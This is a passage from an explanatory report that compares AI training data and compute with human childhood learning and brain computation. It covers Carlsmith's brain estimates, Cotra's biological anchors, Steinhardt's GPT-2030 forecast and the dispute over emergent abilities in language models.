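Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version of the comparison that favours the child much more. In that version, each eye has a million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. Both eyes together then take in 20 megabytes a second, and the child has seen 50 times as much data as the biggest models. Other estimates of the flow go as low as a megabit a second, or an eighth of a megabyte. The table compares all three estimates with training text at four bytes per token.

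| Assumed flow from the eyes | Bytes by age four | Compared with GPT-3's text | Compared with 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 7 × 10^12 | 6 times as much | 6% as much |
| 1 megabyte a second | 5.8 × 10^13 | 48 times as much | half as much |
| 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10^15 | 960 times as much | 10 times as much |

The four-year-old is well ahead of GPT-3 on any of these figures. Whether the child is also ahead of the largest training sets of 2026 depends entirely on which figure for the flow is used.

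A more serious problem is that bytes measure the size of a signal, and most of what the eyes send is repetition. At a megabyte a second, a child who looks at a blank wall for one minute takes in 60 megabytes, the size of about 125 books. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* describes a system from LeCun's own research that predicts an abstract summary of a scene instead of every pixel. It ignores details that nobody could predict, so it would discard most of the 10^14 bytes.

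According to Le's notes, LeCun answers that repetition is useful. A system that learns by predicting one part of its data from another needs those parts to be related, as they are in video. This is a reasonable argument for training on video, but it also means that the calculation shouldn't compare bytes of video directly with bytes of text, as it does.

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, though they get none of the 10^14 bytes of visual data that LeCun counts. Vision therefore can't be what lets children manage with so few words. LeCun's main concern is understanding the physical world, however, and a blind child still learns about that by touching things, hearing them and moving around. Brown University (2026) reports a talk in which LeCun called for "world models", systems that predict what will happen to the world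 after a given action. Unlike a model in pretraining, a blind child can act and find out what happens.

The BabyLM results give LeCun some support. If a model trained on 100 million words performs near chance on questions about everyday situations, children probably don't learn about them from words alone. The failure of the picture models is weaker evidence against him, because they trained on captioned photographs, which are a poor substitute for four years of looking around. But models trained on much more text than a child hears do pick up a lot of this knowledge, so it may be possible to learn about the world from text, though inefficiently.

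### The brain as a number of operations

A brain doesn't add and multiply numbers the way a chip does, so nobody can count its operations directly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, instead asks how fast a computer would need to be to do everything a brain can do, with the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and compared several methods of estimating that speed.

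The method that Carlsmith trusts most starts from the brain's parts. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal, the total is

10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 operations a second at the low end, and

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 at the high end.

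Another method compares part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, with an artificial network that does a similar job, then scales up the network's computation to estimate the whole brain's. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it's unclear how much of that brain region's job the network does.

Physics suggests an upper limit on how many operations a second the brain needs. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation corresponds to at least one erased bit, the brain can't need more operations than that. Carlsmith finds the argument persuasive but not conclusive.

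Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that neuroscientists have no consensus and suspects that the experts who agreed to talk leaned towards low numbers. The figures are estimates of how much computation would be sufficient, and a clever enough program might need much less.

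Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 by age 30. GPT-6 Astra's training run took an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations, about 1,000 times as many. The ratio is about 10 if the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, and about 100,000 if it performs 10^13. At 10^21, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely but doesn't rule out, one brain would take about 11 days to perform as many operations as the whole training run.

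| Training run | Brain time at 10^13 operations a second | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, retrained for BabyLM 2025 (1.2 × 10^18 operations) | 32 hours | 19 minutes | 12 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 1,000 years | 10 years | 36 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 120,000 years | 1,200 years | 12 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 million years | 30,000 years | 300 years |

The middle column matches the times given earlier for a single H100, whose peak speed is almost exactly 10^15 operations a second. For an H100 to do what a brain does, someone would still have to write or train the software.

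By these figures, the billion-per-second machine would need 12 days to do the work of one second of a brain's activity, and 30 million years to do the work of one brain up to age 30. The "well over 100 million years" in Sanderson and Sun's lesson would cover the work of a little more than three such brains. Tens of millions of years on that machine therefore can't show that a calculation is beyond human scale, because it would need that long to match one ordinary person's brain. GPT-6 Astra's 30 billion years is 1,000 times the figure for one brain, so its calculation probably is beyond the scale of one person, though that ratio could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

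If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, by age ten it has done about as many operations as it took to train GPT-3. But GPT-3 processed 2,250 times as many words as the child has heard. The child's brain has therefore done 3 × 10^15 operations for each word heard, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for each word GPT-3 processed. Much of the brain's total goes to seeing, moving and other tasks. Still, children may need so few words partly because their brains do so much more computation for each one.

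BabyLM doesn't test that idea, because its models get about as many words as a child but nowhere near as many operations. Choshen and colleagues considered capping computation but decided against it, partly because entries probably use less than a child's brain does. The table suggests the gap is very large. Adding operations alone may not help much, though. In 2025, when the number of passes was limited, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between an entry's computation and its score in either of the text-only tracks.

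### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's estimate in a 2020 forecast of when someone would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods would reduce that number, and how quickly the largest affordable training run would grow. The forecast date is when the largest affordable run would include as many operations as the training requires.

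Nobody knew how many operations were needed, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, called anchors. Epoch AI lists six:

- The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a brain does while growing up, about 10^24.
- The evolution anchor is the number done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons.
- Three neural network anchors imagine a model that runs at about the speed of a brain, and estimate how much training such a model would need from the behaviour of existing networks. They differ in how long a task the model has to carry out before it finds out how well it did, from seconds to years.
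- The genome anchor is similar, but gives the model about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumed 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, according to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. This comes to about 10^41 operations over a billion years, or around 3,000 a second per worm. The total is 100 trillion times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and Cotra gave it a weight of only 10%. People handle numbers of this size loosely, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives the total as 10^45.

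Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. By 2022 Cotra had moved it to 2040, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that even this now looks late. The main mistake was underestimating how fast methods would improve, which had nothing to do with brains. Cotra expected better methods to make each operation about 1.3 times as useful every year, and Epoch AI's later figure is 3 times. Cotra had relied mostly on a study of how much less computation it took to match AlexNet, an old image classifier, as methods improved, and then assumed slower progress than the study found. Progress in matching AlexNet turned out to be a poor guide to progress at the frontier.

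Including increases in computation, Cotra expected training to become 3.6 times as effective each year, while Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7 times. A trillionfold improvement takes 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the faster rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

By the same arithmetic, the brain estimate matters little to Cotra's forecast. If Carlsmith's figure were a hundred times too low, the anchors that depend on it would rise a hundredfold, but the forecast date would be only about two years later at the faster rate. The same error would make the comparison with GPT-6 Astra almost useless.

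### What evolution had already done

PaLM has since provided a rough test of the lifetime anchor. Its training in 2022 used 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than two and a half times what a brain running at 10^15 operations a second would perform during an upbringing, yet PaLM was far less capable than an adult. An obvious explanation is that a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, doesn't start with random parameters. Frank lists evolution first among the possible reasons why children learn from so little. Some psychologists think infants are born with basic knowledge about objects and other people, while others think the brain's structure makes such knowledge quick to acquire. On either view, counting operations from birth leaves out most of the preparation. If we add evolution's 10^41 operations, no training run has come close to the human total.

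One reply is that almost none of evolution's computation reaches the child directly. What evolution passes on must fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, and it contains no English vocabulary. It can supply a plan for the brain and some rules for learning, but most of what an adult knows has to come from experience.

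This only weakens the objection, because a short plan can save a lot of computation. The code for a transformer fits in a few pages, yet the design greatly reduced the computation needed for translation. Evolution may have produced a similar but more valuable design for learning language.

Language models don't start from nothing either. Researchers spent decades finding designs and training methods that work, and the total for a final training run excludes those experiments. So it seems fairest to compare one training run with one lifetime, and the whole history of research with evolution. The lifetime comparison is then a reasonable measure of scale, but forecasters can't use it to work out how much research is still needed before a run of that size would produce something as capable as a person.

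Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks the right number is between the two. In the *Bio Anchors* account, evolution is blind chance that eventually finds good things, and childhood is an already intelligent mind learning as much as it can from its data. Researchers search more cleverly than evolution did, but they don't yet have a design as good as the brain. But Yudkowsky had little faith in any of these numbers and expected an entirely new approach to AI to make them irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such change had come by 2026, and that progress had mostly followed the measured trends.

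The estimated computation for evolution is still 10^17 times that for a lifetime. AI developers would take about 30 years to increase computation by that factor at Cotra's original rate of improvement, and 16 to 17 years at Epoch AI's.

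## Training compute as years of human work: the GPT-2030 forecast

We can also compare a training run with people without guessing how many operations a brain performs. We estimate how much text the finished model could write using as many operations as its training took, then how long a person would take to think that many words. *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) used this method to forecast the leading language models of 2030.

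Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, forecast what a typical language model would be like in 2030 and called it GPT2030. The organisation that trained it would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. Each copy would think five times as fast as a person, so 1.8 million copies would finish that work in 2.4 months. A million copies learning in parallel would do 2,500 years of learning in a day.

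### From training tokens to years

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes two. The operations used to train on D tokens are therefore enough to generate 3D tokens. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, as many as Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, the conversion is

30 trillion × 3 = 90 trillion tokens,

90 trillion × 0.75 = 67.5 trillion words, and

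67.5 trillion ÷ 380 words a minute = 178 billion minutes, or about 340,000 years.

The number of parameters cancels out, so a small model and a large one trained on the same text get the same number of years, even if the large one does far better work. The result is always about twice the time a person would need to read the training text, because the model could use its training compute to write three times as much text, and a person thinks at 380 words a minute but reads at 250.

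The figure of 380 words a minute is a rough choice. Steinhardt found estimates of 300 words a minute for reading, 160 for speaking and about 400 for listening. For thinking, a study by Korba gave about 380 for the fragments people think in, and about 4,200 when those fragments are expanded into full sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the estimates were close to it. Language models mostly write full sentences, though, and at 4,200 words a minute the 340,000 years would become 31,000. At speaking speed, the figure would be 800,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, equates 50 times human thinking speed with 500 words a second, which implies a human rate of 600 words a minute.

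### How Steinhardt reached 1.8 million years

Steinhardt started from GPT-3, whose training took enough operations to generate 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of thinking at 500 tokens a minute. To project this to 2030, he took an average of two forecasts for the largest training run: 4.7 × 10^28 operations from a study of past trends and 2.3 × 10^27 from the forecasting site Metaculus. The result was 10^28 operations, 33,000 times GPT-3's total.

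The years of work grow more slowly than the operations, because developers use part of the extra computation to make the model larger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so each grows with the square root of total computation. A 33,000-fold increase in computation therefore multiplies the years by about 180, from 3,400 to 620,000. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for its training budget. A model a quarter of the size could have trained on four times as much text on the same budget, which raises the projection to 2.5 million years.

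Steinhardt then lowered the 180-fold increase to a guess of 100-fold to allow for a shortage of text. Multiplying 3,400 × 4 × 100 gives about 1.4 million years, so the published figure of 1.8 million is about a third higher than its inputs imply. The difference is small compared with the stated range of 400,000 to 10 million years, which covers only the middle half of the outcomes Steinhardt considered possible.

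The forecast of 1.8 million years implies a model trained on about 160 trillion tokens. That is more than four times the 36 trillion used for Qwen3, and about half of the usable public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimate exists. Developers could make up the difference with text written by models, which would also change the conversion from training compute to years of work. In reinforcement learning, each token takes about 10 operations per parameter instead of six, so the compute used to train on one token would generate five tokens when the model is in use, instead of three.

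### How long the work would take

The 1.8 million years of work take as many operations as the training run. If the company runs the copies on the same chips just as efficiently, the work takes as long as the training did. Making each copy five times as fast doesn't shorten the work, because the chips can then run only a fifth as many copies. Finishing in 2.4 months (73 days) requires chips that could have trained the model in that time.

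That is a little less than the 78 days for Llama 3.1 405B, and GPT-6 Astra's run may have taken 109. Runs could also get longer. As described earlier, Epoch AI estimates that extending a run beyond about 8.6 months isn't worthwhile. If GPT2030 trained for that long, its 1.8 million years of work would also take 8.6 months, with 2.5 million copies running at human speed or 500,000 at five times human speed.

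Tom Davidson, who has published a similar forecast, found a related mistake in Steinhardt's post. Under the post's own rule, a company can replace 125 copies of a model with one copy that is 25 times as fast by spreading it over more chips, which cuts total output by four-fifths. Steinhardt had written that 360,000 copies could run at 125 times human speed and each do a year's work in three days, but the rule would turn 1.8 million copies into only 14,400. A commenter who passed on Davidson's correction explained that with the higher figure "you are getting compute for free".

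Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at training. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) assumes a utilisation of 5% to 30% for running models, while 30% to 50% is typical for training. At 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the work would take four times as long.

However, a company can run a model on far more chips than it used for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra are equivalent to 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of that. Steinhardt expected that an organisation with a strong enough reason could run ten times as many copies as the training chips allow.

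### Forty million people

*How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (rosehadshar, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, converts the forecast into a number of workers. Steinhardt counts all 8,760 hours in a year because a model doesn't sleep, while a person working eight hours a day, five days a week and 50 weeks a year works 2,000. The 1.8 million years therefore equal 7.9 million ordinary working years. Doing that much work in 2.4 months, a fifth of a year, would take about 40 million people.

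For comparison, rosehadshar puts the number of software engineers in the world at 30 million and the German labour force at 44 million. If the work took 8.6 months instead, 11 million people could match it.

One commenter suggested counting only three-quarters of people's working hours, since people aren't fully productive for all of them. That would raise the 40 million to 53 million. The same commenter calculated that nine billion people working eight hours each would do 8.2 million years of work in a day, or about 6 million after allowing for lost productivity. GPT2030 would do 25,000 years of work a day, or 0.4% of the 6 million.

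The figure of 2,500 years of learning in a day comes from a separate calculation. A million copies running for a day get a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds down. By rosehadshar's estimates, that is more than ten times what all AI researchers do in a day and about a third of what all PhD students do. The company would combine what the copies had learned, as a training program combines corrections from different groups of chips. Very large batches waste some of their text, but Steinhardt expected the loss to be small because batches of millions are already routine.

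However, a model probably learns less from a year of experience than a person does, as commenters on both posts noted. People need far fewer examples and look for gaps in their knowledge, while a model that answers users' questions gets whatever the users happen to ask. One commenter thought the comparison worked better for producing knowledge that others can use, such as scientific papers.

### Tokens and finished work

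The conversion treats a token from a model as equal to a token of human thought. Denain and colleagues tested this assumption for GPT-5, which they estimated generated 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute, a person thinks 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million workers.

They then used software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, compared with 30,000 under the thinking-speed method. This lowers the estimate of 80 million workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million. The same correction lowers Steinhardt's forecast from 1.8 million years to between 54,000 and 540,000.

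A third method divides OpenAI's computing power by the 10^15 operations a second that Carlsmith considers probably enough to match a brain, which gives only about 100,000 workers. Denain and colleagues combined the first two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide partly because the value of a token depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than one would expect from a person's thinking time.

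Models now use many more tokens than they did in 2023, because they write out long reasoning before they answer and work as agents that take many steps on their own. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* estimates that some current agents use between a few million and a few tens of millions of tokens per human workday, and suggests that harder work could take hundreds of millions. Quartz (2026) reports a Stanford study in which agents writing code used 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat and code questions. Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra while trying it out before release. By Steinhardt's conversion, that is 76 years of thinking without sleep, or 330 ordinary working years. Such totals may include text that the model read as well as text it wrote, and the trial clearly did not accomplish 330 years' worth of human work.

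Tokens spent on a failed task also count as much as tokens spent on a successful one. Steinhardt warned that GPT2030 would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and guessed that it could work for several human-equivalent days before needing outside help. The models of 2026 are similarly uneven. According to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models, including the later GPT-6.2 Astra, did Epoch AI's own work to the standard expected of an employee.

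### Dividing the work between copies

Even if every copy worked as well as a person, 1.8 million copies working for a year would rarely achieve as much as one person working for 1.8 million years, because some work has to be done in order, just as each update in a training run can't start until the one before it finishes.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) applies this to research. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many robots, but two research teams that discover the same thing produce only one discovery. Researchers also have to wait for experiments. However many engineers join a factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

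Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies should be easier to coordinate than people, since they start with the same knowledge and can share their results immediately. Trammell still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion in technology, but argues that its timing depends on how many copies can usefully work at once, which researchers have barely studied.

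Steinhardt expected the largest effect in mathematics, where a model needs no laboratory and can check whether a proof is correct. Copies can easily try many problems at once, but even in mathematics, some steps in a long proof may have to wait for earlier ones.

### The forecast and the position in late 2026

By late 2026, models had already passed two of Steinhardt's central estimates for 2030.

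| | Forecast for 2030 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^28 operations | 9.4 × 10^26 (GPT-6 Astra, 2026) |
| Training text | 160 trillion tokens, by implication | 36 trillion (Qwen3, 2025) |
| Speed compared with human thinking | 5 times | 12 times (2026) |
| Copies at human thinking speed, one company | 1.5 to 1.8 million | 26 million (OpenAI, 2025) |

The forecast implies that training compute grows about 2.8-fold a year from GPT-3. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.3 × 10^26 operations by September 2026. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about four times that, and training compute would still have to grow almost elevenfold from there to reach 10^28.

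The speed of 100 tokens a second comes from 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), which assumes that an AI worker produces 57.6 million tokens in 160 hours. GPT-4 produced about eight a second when Steinhardt's team measured it in April 2023. But at the rates Denain and colleagues found for GPT-5, an hour of output at 100 tokens a second would complete between 20 minutes and three and a half hours of human work. Time per task is a better measure of speed, and it is also improving. OpenAI reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes for each task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

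The table's number of copies, 26 million, is GPT-5's 19 trillion tokens a day divided by the 720,000 tokens a person would think in 24 hours. This number of copies is about 15 times the forecast for 2030, five years early. Steinhardt based the forecast on the number of chips used for training, but companies now run models on many more.

The number is likely to keep rising. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the fast memory that AI chips need to estimate how many agents the world's new chips could run. Their longer report estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once for the most capable models. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the capacity to run agents has also been growing faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6× in a year. A conversion based on operations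 alone doesn't account for this faster growth.

### What could stop the growth

The largest training run has to grow by about 1.7-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra to reach 10^28 operations by the end of 2030. The recent trend is about 5-fold a year, so the forecast could hold even if growth slows considerably.

The limit on the length of training runs would not be enough to prevent it. Training times have been growing 1.4-fold a year, and without that growth, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. The limit depends on how fast methods improve, which Epoch AI estimates at 2-fold to 6-fold a year. By the formula given earlier, the best length is 12 months if methods improve 2-fold a year and less than six months if they improve 6-fold.

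Limits on investment could slow growth more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that OpenAI's computing power has grown about 4-fold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total at the end of that year. If they started from 20% and both grew 4-fold a year while the total kept tripling, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and it would have to more than double every year to sustain 4-fold growth. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

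*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that once funding can no longer increase, training compute will grow only 1.4-fold a year. If this slower growth had begun right after GPT-6 Astra, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 4 × 10^27 operations, and no run would reach 10^28 until 2033.

Training also competes for chips with serving customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The time chips take to exchange data also eventually limits the size of a single run, but Strange Loop Canon quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 2 × 10^28 operations for this limit, twice what the forecast training run would need.

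If text ran short, the same training compute would equal fewer years of human work. With only the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, a company could still use 10^28 operations by training a model with 46 trillion active parameters, instead of training one with 10 trillion active parameters on 160 trillion tokens. Each token from the larger model would take more than four times as many operations to generate, so the total would fall from 1.8 million years to about 400,000.

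## Does more computation make a difference in kind? The dispute over emergent abilities

GPT-6 Astra's training run took about two billion times as many operations as AlexNet's. The argument that such numbers make today's AI different in kind from earlier machine learning, and not just larger, has three steps:

1. Current models take vastly more computation to train than earlier systems did.
2. A large enough change in quantity brings new qualities.
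3. Experience with earlier systems is therefore a poor guide to current and future ones.

The estimates of training compute support the first step. The dispute is about whether the second step is true of AI, and how much of the third follows from it.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that quantity can turn into quality has a well-known source in physics. *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) argued that knowing the laws for single particles isn't enough to work out how large collections of them will behave. A four-atom ammonia molecule turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy does so at a tenth of that rate, and a sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never does, though all three obey the same quantum laws. Physicists also had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which some cold materials lose all electrical resistance,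 30 years before they explained it. Anderson thought there might be no useful parallel between these simple physical cases and living things or societies.

Steinhardt (2022), in *future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, applied the idea to AI, a year before making the GPT2030 forecast. The post is part of a series called "More Is Different for AI". Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any new quality that comes from an increase in quantity, and "phase transition" for the cases where the change is sharp. The post has four main examples:

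- Cheap storage made it practical to learn from data. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949.
- Faster chips and larger datasets made deep neural networks practical. With few resources, simpler methods usually did better.
- GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do new tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had trained them to do so.
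- Small networks trained on logic and arithmetic puzzles had learned their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed on new ones. After about 100,000 steps they suddenly began to get the new ones right, which researchers call grokking.

Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that trends will break more and more often. Four examples chosen by one person are weak evidence for that, and Steinhardt admits that the list probably favours recent events. One commenter on *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* objected that the examples show only that such changes are hard to predict, not that anyone has a better method than following trends. Steinhardt replied that machine-learning researchers rely about 95% on data and 5% on philosophical reasoning to make predictions, and that a more even split would be better.

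Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is another common source. Sutton reviewed 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision, and concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of the subject. This is a reason to expect computation to matter, but Sutton makes no claim about sudden changes. The essay counts slightly against the third step, because Sutton treats experience with earlier systems as a good guide to later ones.

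Sanderson and Sun, whose lesson popularised the 100-million-year figure, call a model's specific behaviour "an emergent phenomenon". They mean that it results from how training adjusts hundreds of billions of parameters, which makes a particular prediction hard to explain. They don't conclude that large models differ in kind from small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that researchers have used "emergent" both for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train for and for sudden jumps in test scores, which most of the dispute is about.

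### Loss falls smoothly

The main evidence against sudden change is how steadily models improve at predicting text. Researchers measure this by pretraining loss, the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the true next token a probability p, its error on that token is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69 and 10% gives 2.3, so a lower loss means better predictions.

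In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted simple formulas, now called scaling laws, that predict loss from parameters, data or compute. With enough text and a well-chosen model size, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by

10^−0.05 = 0.89,

a cut of about 11%. The pattern held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million. The shape of the model hardly mattered, since changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

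Kaplan and colleagues knew that this law must eventually fail, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They calculated that it would contradict their other results at about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that models might at that point have learned everything reliable that text could teach them. GPT-6 Astra's training run used about a thousand times as many operations.

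*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* corrected the law in 2022, using over 400 models. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that, given ten times the compute, developers train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. The 2022 paper recommended making both about 3.2 times as large. To test this, its team trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of Google DeepMind's Gopher, on over four times as much text. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher but did better on a wide range of tasks.

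The corrected formula also has a floor, for the part of text that no model could predict. With N parameters and D training tokens,

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

Liu derives from this that the lowest loss achievable with compute C is about 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the part above the 1.7 floor by 30%, but at GPT-3's scale this reduces the total loss by only 4%. The table shows the loss this formula gives for four models, based on their training compute, and the last column converts that loss back into a probability.

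| Training compute | Loss from the formula | Typical probability of the true next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's (1.9 × 10^21) | 2.27 | 10% |
| GPT-3's (3.14 × 10^23) | 1.96 | 14% |
| GPT-4's (2.1 × 10^25) | 1.83 | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra's (9.4 × 10^26) | 1.78 | 17% |
| Unlimited | 1.70 | 18% |

These figures are estimates of what the best model would achieve with the methods and text of 2022. They aren't measurements of the four models, and the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen unusually fast in 2026. But by these estimates, a 3,000-fold increase in compute, from GPT-3's to GPT-6 Astra's, raises the typical probability by only three percentage points.

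Researchers can miss even this smooth trend if they try too few training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters, varying settings such as how far each update moves the parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations it was clearly visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

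A smooth average also does not rule out jumps in particular abilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements". They compared loss to economic growth, which does not show which technologies people will invent.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

GPT-3's arithmetic was an early example. OpenAI tested each size of the model on 2,000 random problems of each type, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The version with 13 billion parameters solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and less than 10% of any harder type. The full model, with 13 times as many parameters, got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit, but only about 25% with four digits and 9% with five. Memorization can't explain much of this, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions.

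*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected many such cases in 2022. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. The researchers ran few new experiments. They mostly took published scores for several families of models, each trained at a range of sizes, and plotted them against training compute. On an emergent task, the score stays close to what random guessing would get as compute grows, often by several powers of ten, and then rises well above it. The table shows where some of these rises began.

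| Ability | Smallest model to show it | Training compute | GPT-6 Astra's compute, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better at eight-digit addition by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10^19 | 11 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 41,000 |
| Doing better at maths word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7,200 |
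| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,000 |
| Answering questions that invite common false beliefs | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1,900 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 380 |

LaMDA was a Google model built for conversation. The smallest version that was useful for addition with written-out steps needed 1/3,500 of the compute that GPT-3 needed to start getting four-digit sums right in one go, but researchers had also trained LaMDA specifically to write out the steps.

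The last row, the Word in Context task, gives the best reason to take jumps seriously. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, and proposed one that reads text in both directions. PaLM then did better than guessing with essentially the old design and more compute. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have expected PaLM to fail.

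The thresholds also change as data and training methods improve. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a LaMDA model, both more than twice its size, had not. One team found that training a model on written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another soon got similar results with 11 billion. The figures in the table are therefore the compute at which researchers first saw each ability, not the minimum it requires.

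### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. They start from a model whose loss falls smoothly, so the probability that it gets any one token right rises smoothly too. If the test requires k tokens in a row to be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, the probability of a fully correct answer is

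p × p × … × p = p^k.

Take a sum with a five-digit answer, and suppose that each digit is one token.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

The number of correct digits rises steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets 0.03% of whole answers right would answer about one question in 3,000 correctly, so on a test of 100 it would almost certainly score zero and appear to have no ability.

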